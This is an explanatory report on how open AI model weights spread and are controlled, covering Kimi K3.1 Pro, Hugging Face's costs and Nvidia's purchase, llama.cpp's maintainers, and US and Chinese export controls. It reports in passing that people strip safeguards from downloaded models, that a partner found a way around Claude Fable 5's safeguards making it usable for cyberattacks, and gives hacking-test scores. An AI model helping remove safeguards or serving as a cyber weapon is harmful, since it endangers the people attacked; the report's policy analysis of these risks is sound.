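Moonshot published the weights of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in early November 2026. ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* describes it as K3 with a large amount of extra reinforcement learning and some changes to the attention layers. It has as many parameters as K3 and would still need about 1.4 TB at four bits. The price fell to $10 per million output tokens, so the $2.4 million that would have bought 160 billion tokens from K3 now buys 240 billion from a better model. Falling prices make hosted access more attractive but don't help people who want to run the model themselves.

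Smaller models are much more likely to bring K3's abilities to laptops. DeepSeek released six small models trained on R1's answers, but Moonshot released none with K3 (爱范儿, 2026, *Kimi K3开源最大的好处，不是给你下载来用*). Others can train their own on K3's answers. Generating a set of examples as large as DeepSeek's, 4.3 billion tokens, would cost about $65,000 at K3's price. Fortune reports that the US company Thinking Machines used an earlier Kimi model, K2.5, to generate some of the training data for its model Inkling.

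Small models may already have caught up with K3 in some areas without learning from it. In July, K3 scored 67.5% on DeepSWE, a programming test. ITHome's figures from early November show DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash at 77%. The DeepSeek model also beat K3 on Moonshot's own coding test, 76.1% to 72.9%, though K3 kept a narrow lead on advanced science questions. The previous DeepSeek version, V4 Flash, runs on a 128 GB laptop. If V4.1 Flash is about the same size, laptop owners could run a model that matches K3 on some programming tests less than four months after K3's release.

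This also limits what Moonshot can achieve by leaving dangerous abilities out of its own models. According to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the company removed cybersecurity data from K3.1 Pro's training to make the model less useful to attackers. The published model solved 81% of the problems on an internal security test, while a version without the restriction solved 90.5%. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test.

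## Hugging Face: one company behind most downloads

Whisper, Stable Diffusion and Kimi K3 come from different developers, but people can download all three from Hugging Face, a model hub, which is a website that stores weights and serves them for download. The copies of VibeVoice that stayed available after Microsoft withdrew it are there too. The company started in 2016 with a consumer chatbot and changed direction after Transformers, a free software library it had published, became more popular than the chatbot. According to Lee and colleagues, who studied the development of llama.cpp, Hugging Face's business depends on remaining the default place to find open models.

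In October 2022 the hub had recently passed 50,000 models and 100,000 users, according to *Libraries, Integrations and Hubs for Decentralized AI using IPFS* (2022). By September 2026 it had more than 3 million models and 18 million users, according to Nvidia's chief executive, Huang (2026). His *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* announced that the chip company had agreed to buy the hub for $12.93 billion.

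### Who pays for a free download

Copying a model costs the user almost nothing because somebody else stores the original and pays to send it. In October 2025 the hub held more than 77 petabytes (77,000 terabytes) in 6 million repositories, each a folder for one model, dataset or application, according to Hugging Face's *huggingface_hub v1.0* (2025). The average repository was about 13 GB, close to the size of the four-bit model with 27 billion parameters.

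Hugging Face's *Storage limits* lists extra public storage for paying customers at $12 per terabyte a month. At that price, the hub's 77 petabytes would cost about $11 million a year. The company's own costs are presumably lower, and customers already pay for some of the private storage.

Sending a popular file costs much more than storing it. Hugging Face serves downloads through CloudFront, Amazon's worldwide delivery network. At the 5 cents a gigabyte assumed earlier for the leaked LLaMA files, one full download of Kimi K3 would cost $78, as much as storing it for four months at the hub's list price. Stable Diffusion 1.5 at one point got over 3 million downloads a month. If each had transferred a 4.2 GB file, Hugging Face would have sent 12.6 petabytes and paid $630,000 a month at the same rate. The real bill was probably much smaller, because large customers negotiate discounts and a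 counted download doesn't always transfer the whole model.

Hugging Face (2024) reported that people in 88 countries uploaded 130.8 terabytes to its hub on 11 October 2024. Downloads are probably far larger, since thousands of people can download a file that its developer uploads once.

Hugging Face covers these costs with money from businesses and investors. Lee and colleagues cite an estimate of about $70 million in revenue in 2023, mostly from private, managed versions of the platform. The National CIO Review's *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face for $12.9 Billion* gives a more recent figure of about $150 million. A hobbyist can therefore publish a model worldwide without paying for the traffic. Shawn Presser needed Cloudflare to avoid that expense when he distributed LLaMA.

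Free accounts get public storage only on a "best-effort" basis, and Hugging Face asks people to make large uploads useful to others, as measured by likes or downloads. The company began selling extra public storage in February 2026, according to its *Changelog* (2026). Volunteers who post hundreds of quantized versions of other people's models now have to fit them within a quota or pay. Extra storage costs $12 per terabyte per month, or 16 cents a month for a 13.5 GB file, so the charge matters only to people who upload a great deal.

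No public archive of software could easily take over the hub's collection. Software Heritage, a non-profit hosted by the French research institute Inria, tries to preserve all publicly available source code, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. *The Energy-Throughput Trade-off in Lossless-Compressed Source Code Storage* (2026) reports that the archive held just over 2 petabytes from more than 400 million projects in October 2025. The hub held about 38 times as much. A backup would cost roughly $11 million a year, which a government could afford if it decided that model weights were worth preserving.

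### Nvidia's agreement to buy the hub

Hugging Face had earlier avoided depending on one large owner. Its 2023 investors, who valued it at $4.5 billion, included Google, Amazon, Nvidia, Intel and AMD, which compete with one another. In 2025 it turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia that would have valued it at $7 billion, according to Fortune (2026). Lee and colleagues report that it did not want a single investor able to influence its decisions.

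In the summer of 2026 Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, approached Nvidia after concluding that his company needed more computing power and support to grow. The two companies agreed terms within weeks. About $11.9 billion will go to shareholders, and Nvidia has set aside up to $1 billion in shares to persuade employees to stay. The total is about 86 times Hugging Face's yearly revenue, which suggests that Nvidia values the hub's position more than its current sales.

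On 4 December 2026 the companies still expected to complete the deal in the first half of 2027, subject to regulators' approval, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026). Huang's departure from Nvidia on 12 November had raised questions about the purchase, but the board reinstated him and he returned on 1 December. Delangue said the plan had not changed.

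Huang promised that the hub would stay open to models from every developer and would keep supporting rival chips and cloud companies. Users will not have to buy or rent Nvidia hardware to build or run anything through the site. These promises matter because Nvidia sells the chips most hosting companies use and is the largest contributor of open models and data to the hub, with more than 500 models.

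An owner could keep all of these promises and still favour its own products. It could improve the tools for its own chips first, or change the order of search results. Search rankings matter on a site with 3 million models because few people look beyond the first page. An earlier version of the hub's search sorted results by a score based on the previous week's downloads and likes, according to ZenML's *Scaling Infrastructure for 3 Million Open-Source AI Models*. This rule is fairly neutral, though it favours models that are already popular. Huang made no commitment about ranking in the announcement.

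The US Department of Justice has been asking about similar risks. NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say* cites two unnamed sources who said officials wanted to know whether Nvidia would gain control of a fundamental distribution point for AI, and how it might use the hub to harm rivals. Such questions are routine in large mergers and may not lead to any action.

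### Who maintains llama.cpp

Hugging Face also employs the people who maintain llama.cpp, the main program for running models at home. Georgi Gerganov and the rest of llama.cpp's founding team joined in February 2026. Lee and colleagues studied the project's development using 7,681 changes that its maintainers accepted between March 2023 and March 2026. They sorted the changes by the files affected and used email addresses, profiles and membership lists to identify the programmers' employers.

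Individual contributors made about 65% of the accepted changes in the project's first months and about 30% by 2026. Companies and the core team made up the difference. Individuals didn't necessarily do less work, because the project grew a great deal. The affiliations are uncertain, because many programmers don't list an employer.

Much of the growth came from code for the 17 kinds of hardware interface the program supports. The table shows the four chip makers' interfaces with the most accepted changes, and each one's share of downloads of the ready-made versions labelled by hardware.

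| Chip maker | Accepted changes | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | About 800 | 24.3% |
| Apple | About 420 | 8.7% |
| Intel | About 280 | 4.5% |
| Huawei | About 130 | 6.3% |

Apple, Intel and Huawei sell few or no chips to the world's large AI data centres, so home computers give them a market where Nvidia is easier to challenge. The core team and outside programmers did most of the work on the code for Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia's engineers did little. The most active individual was a researcher at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. AMD and the Chinese chip maker Moore Threads added thin layers of code that let their chips reuse the Nvidia version.

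Nvidia put more effort into Vulkan, an interface meant to work on any company's graphics chips. Its share of the changes to the Vulkan code rose from almost nothing in 2024 to about half by 2026. One of Nvidia's changes added a feature that works only on its own hardware, and another contributor immediately asked whether a version for all chips could follow. The change made the shared code faster only for Nvidia's customers, though Vulkan still worked on other chips.

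Model developers contributed much less. By 2026 the program supported 104 families of models, and it needs new code to run each new design. Lee and colleagues looked at the 69 families with at least five accepted changes and found that the typical developer had contributed nothing to the code for its own models. Developers made 6.7% of these changes, the core team made 34.4%, and people with no known affiliation made 30.2%. So a company that publishes weights gets much of the work of making them usable on laptops done for free.

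### Could somebody else take over the software?

Lee and colleagues argue that local inference moves computing onto people's own machines but shifts control to hardware makers and the hub. Hugging Face programmers helped write the script that converts weights into llama.cpp's file format and the feature that downloads models straight from the hub. The usual steps are to find a model on Hugging Face, convert it with that script and run it with software that Hugging Face employees maintain. If the sale goes through, all of those employees will work for Nvidia.

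However, llama.cpp still has the MIT License, so anyone may publish a modified version, as volunteers did with VibeVoice's code. Neither Hugging Face nor Nvidia can switch off a copy already on a laptop. The program can also open a file from any source, so users can ignore the built-in link to the hub.

Taking over llama.cpp would be harder because it needs constant work. The 7,681 changes come to about seven a day for three years, and Chinese developers alone released nine new model designs that needed support in the last quarter of 2025. A copy without full-time programmers would keep running the models it already supported but would fall behind on new ones. So the argument about control is convincing for future models but much weaker for models people already have.

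A rival version would also need money. Gerganov set up a company in 2023 with support from two investors, but this did not provide lasting funds for maintenance, and joining Hugging Face was the easiest solution. Lee and colleagues recommend public funding for this kind of software, and a rule requiring developers of large open models to supply tested code for at least one kind of hardware other than Nvidia's. Public funding would address the lack of lasting funds that led the team to give up its independence. The rule would spread the work more fairly, but a developer in another country could ignore it, and people would still want to run its model.

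Competition among chip makers offers some protection too. Apple, Intel, AMD and Huawei all benefit when llama.cpp runs well on their products. If Nvidia neglected their hardware, any of them could afford to pay a few programmers to maintain a separate version.

### What a hub can control

Hugging Face lets developers gate a model. People then have to log in, share their contact details and accept the developer's conditions before they can download it. Developers can approve requests automatically or check them one at a time. Gating lets a developer identify the first recipients but, like Meta's application form for LLaMA, it can't stop them from passing on copies.

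The hub can also delete a model or refuse to accept it, for example under its ban on depicting people without their consent. Less drastically, a hub can leave a model out of search results or attach a warning to its page.

Robert Gorwa and Michael Veale examined hubs as possible points of regulation in *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2024). According to Lee and colleagues' summary, Gorwa and Veale argue that hubs could give regulators a fair and proportionate way to act, but would benefit from outside help with analysing models. Dealing with one company is much easier for a regulator than finding millions of users. But models are hard to moderate because they are open-ended tools as well as pieces of content. A moderator can usually judge a photograph by looking at it, but has to run a model to judge it, and nobody can try every possible prompt.

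The number of uploads makes this worse. The hub grew from about 2 million public models in October 2025 to about 3 million in early September 2026, or roughly 3,000 more a day. Spending half an hour reviewing each one would take nearly 200 people working eight hours a day, seven days a week. A hub therefore has to rely on automatic checks, user reports and uploaders' own descriptions. These work best against files whose names make their purpose plain.

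People can also remove a model's safeguards after downloading it, and the number of such altered models on the hub rose from about 600 in 2024 to over 6,000 in 2026. That is still only about 0.2% of the models there. Some people want them for ordinary reasons, such as writing horror stories, so deleting them all would affect many harmless users. But keeping them lets people with worse intentions download a finished version without the skill to make one.

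Nvidia's ownership could affect how strictly the hub polices its models. Nvidia earns more from chips when people run more models, so it has a reason to keep restrictions light. But it also has more to lose from a scandal than a company with $150 million in revenue, and more money to spend on moderation. It is hard to say which will matter more.

### Models left open to the internet

The people who run a hub cannot see how a model is used after it is downloaded, but outsiders sometimes can. Ollama, a popular program built on llama.cpp, normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on. Some users change this setting to reach the model from other devices, and end up letting anyone on the internet use it.

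The security companies SentinelOne and Censys searched for these open servers over 293 days and reported in January 2026 that they had found about 175,000 in 130 countries, with around 30% in China. Nearly half could use tools, so the model could, for example, run code or contact other services as well as write text. At least 201 had settings meant to remove safety limits.

An open server gives criminals something close to a free hosted model without a provider. A stranger can send it requests without an account, while the owner pays for the electricity and may never notice. If the stranger uses it to write scam emails, investigators who trace the computer will find the owner rather than the scammer. Neither the developer nor Hugging Face can shut the server down, though an internet provider could warn the owner or block the connection.

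The figures do not measure how much abuse there was. The 175,000 servers were not all online at once, and some may be the same machine at different addresses. The 201 with altered settings are about 0.1% of the total, but that is a minimum, because the researchers could not see every server's settings. The study is stronger evidence of careless owners than of widespread crime. Better default settings and warnings in the software would probably help more than rules for hubs.

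### Other places to get a file

Deleting a model from Hugging Face deters casual users, as the removal of VibeVoice probably did, but anyone who already has a copy can upload it elsewhere. They could use another hub, such as Alibaba's Chinese hub, ModelScope, where an American court order or a decision by Nvidia would not remove anything. They could also use a peer-to-peer network such as BitTorrent, which spread LLaMA. *Libraries, Integrations and Hubs for Decentralized AI using IPFS* explored sharing models through IPFS, a similar system that identifies a file by its contents rather than its location. Any computer with a copy can therefore supply the file.

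The hub's importance to a model's spread therefore depends partly on file size. People can send a 67 MB add-on through almost any messaging service. Kimi K3 is 1.56 terabytes, so sending out 1,000 full copies at 5 cents a gigabyte would cost a volunteer $78,000. A peer-to-peer network avoids that bill only if enough people are willing to store and send a file that large. Losing access to the hub would slow the spread of the largest models most, but the organisations with enough chips to run them can also most easily pay for another source.

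## Export controls on model weights

Hugging Face can delete a file from its own pages, but it can't control who gets the file elsewhere. Governments have tried to do that with export controls, which require a company to get a licence before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. The United States has applied such controls to AI models twice, first to weights in 2025 and then to two hosted models in 2026. China proposed its own controls in October 2026.

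### The 2025 rule and published weights

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the US Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. Most of this "AI Diffusion Rule" concerned chips, but it also created a category called 4E091 for the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about 30 times as many as DeepSeek-V3 needed. Developers would have needed a licence to send such weights abroad, unless the recipient was a company from a listed allied country and kept them in a secure facility.

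The Bureau accounted for how easily people can alter models. Under the regulation, which the AGORA policy archive reproduces as *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), a foreign-made model stayed in the category after fine-tuning or quantization, so rounding its weights to four bits did not exempt it. The Bureau also claimed authority over weights that foreign companies trained in data centres with US-controlled chips. It warned cloud companies that renting out computing for such training might help a customer break the law.

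4E091 did not cover published weights. Under the export regulations, software or technology is published once the public can get it without restrictions on passing it on, and posting it on an open website is enough. VibeVoice, with its MIT License, meets this definition. LLaMA did not meet it in February 2023, because Meta gave the model only to approved applicants and did not let them share it. 4E091 would not have covered either model anyway, because both were far too small.

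The Bureau exempted published weights because it judged that, for the time being, the economic and social benefits of letting developers publish them without a licence outweighed the risks. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best published one, since nobody would smuggle out a model when a better one was free. Each improvement in open models would therefore have released more closed models from control. No open-weight model had yet crossed the threshold (Meta's largest had taken about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train), so the exemption for published weights mattered mainly for future models.

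The rule never took practical effect. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but on 13 May the Bureau announced that it would rescind the rule. It told its officials not to enforce the rule and promised a formal notice and a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

The US government had faced a similar problem with encryption software. In the early 1990s it classed strong encryption as a munition, and exporters needed a licence. Phil Zimmermann's program PGP spread abroad over the internet anyway, and a criminal investigation of Zimmermann ended in 1996 without charges. Supporters then printed the source code in books, which they could legally export, and volunteers overseas scanned it. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued for the right to publish an encryption program, and in 1999 a panel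 of appeal judges found that the licensing rules violated the constitutional protection of free speech. The court agreed to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules in 2000. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that weights resemble encryption more than centrifuges, because anyone can distribute them instantly. Weights are as easy to copy as the paper suggests, but the largest models need a data centre to run, while an encryption program runs on any computer. People also read and write source code, which helped Bernstein's case, but they don't read the trillion weights of a large model. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system regardless.

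### The June 2026 letter to Anthropic

Thirteen months after abandoning the rule, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two models in a private letter, which Anthropic received on 12 June 2026. The letter required a licence before any foreign person could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), this included the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

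Fable had gone on sale only that Tuesday, according to ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*. Some commentators give 1 July as its release date, but that is when it returned to sale. Those who doubt that Moonshot had time to distil Fable for Kimi K3 should therefore count a few extra days in June.

The two sides disagree about why the letter was necessary. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way around Fable's safeguards that made the model usable as a cyber weapon. He said Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique had turned up a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing the demonstration.

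A second letter on 26 June exempted "certain trusted partners", and Fable returned on 1 July with additional safeguards, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. Mythos stayed available only to approved US institutions. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) stress that businesses and government users in allied countries had lost access without warning and had no remedy under their contracts.

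### Is a prompt and a reply an export?

When somebody abroad sends Fable a question and gets an answer, it isn't obvious that anything has been exported. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes three things the government might have meant to control: the weights, dangerous answers, and any use of the running model.

The weights are the clearest case because they are the technology itself, but they stay on the host's servers when a customer sends a prompt. A control on weights alone would mostly affect Anthropic's foreign engineers, some of whom might be best able to repair the safeguards.

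Export controls could plausibly apply to a model's dangerous answers too. The regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use controlled items, and instructions for building a cyberattack tool could fit that definition. This might justify blocking certain answers, but Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter covered the models as a whole and didn't say which answers were the problem.

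Treating all use of the model as an export is the hardest position to defend. The government can rely on the idea of a "deemed export", under which releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. But the Bureau said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside its regulations. A Fable user sees only the model's answers, not its weights or code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members did not think existing law already covered it.

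The government's best reply is that access may give away some of the technology, because a customer who collects enough answers can train an imitation, a process called distillation. Harvard Law Review compares this to reverse engineering. Programmers can work backwards from a finished program to something like its source code, yet the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner the finished program as a deemed export. The comparison helps Anthropic, though a court might give distillation more weight than reverse engineering because developers have made it cheap and routine.

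The letter also cited a regulation about military-intelligence users in particular countries, including Russia and China, but the order applied to foreigners from every country. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, arguing that using a hosted model is not a release. That seems the stronger position under the existing regulations. The argument made little difference to customers because Anthropic complied with the order immediately, while publicly disagreeing with it.

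### What a letter cannot switch off

The day after the shutdown, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT License and advertised that customers in any country could download it and run it themselves. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) presents this as a response to the American order. Z.ai could not have made the model in a day, but it could have changed its advertising in that time. People who had downloaded GLM-5.2 would keep it whatever the U.S. government did next.

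Model weights are harder to control in practice than use of a hosted model, even though they fit the legal definition of an export better. Weights are clearly technology, but once a developer publishes them, they fall outside the regulations and nobody can recall them. It is doubtful that using a hosted model counts as an export, yet the government stopped such use worldwide in an evening.

### American proposals against Chinese models

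Kimi K3's release in July turned attention to models coming into the United States. Some officials suggested that the administration was about to restrict Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation of American ones, according to Tech Policy Press. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions, according to Trivium China Podcast's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments*.

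Putting Moonshot on the Commerce Department's Entity List would make it harder for the company to get American chips, but would not in itself stop Americans from downloading K3. Companies on the list generally can't buy goods and technology covered by US export controls without a licence, and the department's default is to refuse one. The department listed Z.ai in January 2025, when the company was called Zhipu. Z.ai later released GLM-5.2, and in October 2026 it was selling through Amazon's cloud service, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

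Treasury sanctions could stop American companies from doing business with Moonshot. That would threaten the revenue-sharing agreements Moonshot wants with Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Free downloads might still be legal, because the main sanctions law doesn't let the government restrict "informational materials", and a lawyer could argue that weights belong in that category. In that case, sanctions would be much more likely to affect large hosting companies than someone with a copy at home.

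A third approach is to make hosts liable for harm. *The Open-Weight Paradox* recommends that commercial distributors of open-weight models bear a proportionate share of legal responsibility for foreseeable harms. The idea comes from the European Union's revised product liability law, which covers software. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) also focuses on companies that provide access, and urges governments to drop export controls that don't achieve their aims.

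Liability would give hosts a reason to check who their customers are, which K3's licence does not require. It would work best for models as large as K3, which few people can run without a host. For a model that fits on a laptop, it would mostly affect users who don't mind leaving a record with a company.

### The industry letter and the risk each release adds

On 24 July, more than 200 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Microsoft published. They argued that open weights let start-ups and universities build on advanced models without training their own, and create competition in models, chips and cloud services. Customers can run the models on their own machines, keep control of their data and avoid depending on one supplier. Fable's shutdown six weeks earlier had shown how suddenly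 customers could lose a hosted model.

The signatories also argued that open models help security because outside researchers can examine them for flaws, and because defenders need tools as capable as the attackers'. This is convincing about finding flaws but less so about fixing them. As the signatories concede, developers can't control weights after releasing them, so attackers can keep using the old version even when a repaired one is available.

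Many signatories would also profit from free weights. Nvidia sells chips to people who run the models, and Amazon rents out servers. This helps explain why companies that keep their own best models private were willing to sign, though it doesn't make their arguments wrong.

Anthropic did not sign the letter. In June it had said that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments, under a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. That power could extend to publishing weights, whereas the letter warned against "premature restrictions on open models". Anthropic also earns its money from hosted access, so cheap open models compete with it.

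Tech Policy Press took a position between the two, calling a ban on open models a terrible idea but arguing that their developers should still have to reduce foreseeable risks. The White House chose a weaker measure, a voluntary system for reviewing new models. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* reports that the final version apparently leaves out open-weight models.

An older test is "marginal risk", the risk that publishing a model's weights adds beyond what already exists from closed models, other software and search engines. NTIA assessed this risk in a 2024 report for the Biden administration. It found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights at the time and advised the government to keep monitoring them.

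K3 is better at hacking than the best earlier open-weight model but worse than the best closed models. The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart tested it in July, and Woodward and Rogoyski summarise the results. On a test of writing attacks against 41 recent flaws in browser software, K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for the best earlier open-weight model. It never achieved the most serious outcome, running its own code on the target, which the best closed models managed for about 20 of the flaws. It completed a simulated attack on a company network once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times.

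For a criminal whom Anthropic or OpenAI would refuse or report, the best earlier open model is a fairer comparison than those closed models, and K3 was a clear improvement on it. K3 seems to add nothing compared with the closed models, but the testers had turned off those models' safeguards, which ordinary customers can't do. A series of improvements like K3's could add up to a large risk even if each release passed the test. Regulators could avoid this by comparing each new model with a fixed baseline as well as with the latest competitor.

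### China's draft licences

The Chinese government began considering limits of its own. On 16 October 2026 its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's list of restricted exports, 23 of them in AI. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that developers would need a licence to export the weights of a model that meets any one of three conditions:

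- its training took at least 10²⁶ operations
- it has at least two trillion parameters
- it ranks among the world's top ten on measures such as performance, usage or safety

No Chinese model met the first condition at the time, because the largest Chinese training runs had used roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Four recent Chinese models, including K3, met the second. That condition suits a country short of chips, where developers favour large mixture-of-experts models, but a developer could avoid it by keeping its models just below two trillion parameters. The third is vague enough to cover almost any successful model, because the draft does not specify which rankings count.

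China's commerce ministry said that technology already in the public domain would be exempt from the controls and that open-source projects would get licences automatically once they registered, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that foreigners could also keep using Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The Chinese draft restricts weights and leaves most hosted access alone, while the American letter of June did the opposite.

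Consultation on the draft ended on 15 November, but a temporary duty to register exports began on the day of the announcement. Moonshot still published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, in early November, so the draft had evidently not stopped large releases by then. It may even have led to some earlier releases, because anything made public before the final rules would be exempt.

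Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, thinks Beijing is showing that it could cut off the supply of open models, rather than cutting it off. An automatic licence fits that reading because it puts little burden on developers but gives the government advance notice of each release, and the government could later stop approving them.

### Which points of control still work

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but that export controls can still work at the right "chokepoints". The measures governments have tried or discussed differ greatly in whom they reach.

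| Measure | Whom it reaches | Whom it misses | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US licence for weights (4E091) | Developers of closed models | Developers who publish their weights | Abandoned in May 2025 |
| US letter on hosted models | Anthropic, as host | Anyone running a downloaded model | Fable restored on 1 July |
| US sanctions on a Chinese developer | US hosts that need a contract with it | People who already have the file | Raised in July |
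| US trade blacklisting | Sellers of chips and other technology | People who download the weights | Already used against Z.ai |
| Liability for US hosts | Hosts and other commercial distributors | Foreign hosts and laptop users | Proposed by commentators |
| Chinese licence for weights | Chinese developers, before release | Anyone with weights already public | Draft, with registration in force |
| US licences for chips | Chip sellers and the developers who need them | Anyone using a model already trained | Extended on 19 November |

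None of these measures removes model weights already on someone's laptop. To do that, a government would have to make possessing them a crime, as the UK has done with AI tools for generating child abuse images, and it could hardly justify that for a general-purpose model.

Governments have the best chance of controlling weights before publication, but only the developer's own government can easily do so. The US government can't require Moonshot to get a licence for weights it publishes in China, except perhaps through the chips Moonshot trained them on.

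Chips are easier to control than weights because sellers have to ship them. Since 19 November 2026 the United States has required licences to send the most advanced AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*. The rule also affects Chinese developers because they rent computing abroad. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to foreign computing.

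If Moonshot released a model once a year instead of every six months, its newest model would be six months old on average instead of three. The extra three months is substantial compared with the lag of about four months between the best open and closed models, although releases from other Chinese developers could make up for some of this delay. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out that chip controls can slow the training of future models but cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing weights it has already trained.

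Graylin and Rosenwasser doubt that chip controls have worked at all, and think the pressure may have pushed Chinese companies to build cheaper models and give them away. Chinese models did come closer to American ones during three years of tightening restrictions, but the gap might have narrowed faster without the controls. China's developers are still short of computing power, which suggests the controls have hindered them.

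Their objection to cutting off hosted models is stronger. When Washington shows that access can end overnight, foreign customers have a reason to look for models it can't switch off, and the most capable downloadable models are Chinese. Just Security similarly argues that shutting down the development of American open models would probably not slow China and would send the rest of the world to Chinese models.

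Both arguments depend on users having a good substitute, and increasingly they do. In mid-2026, Chinese models handled about 61% of the tokens on the marketplace OpenRouter. That figure overstates their overall share because it excludes the many customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. Much of the rise in their share came before the June letter, so low prices probably explain more of it than fear of being cut off.

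A foreign company that downloads a Chinese model can still depend on the US government for access to the chips to run it. A Malaysian cloud company can download K3.1 Pro for free, but it now needs an American licence to buy the newest chips. US companies with data centres in Malaysia are exempt, so a Malaysian customer who wants to run the Chinese model on the fastest hardware may end up renting that hardware from an American firm.
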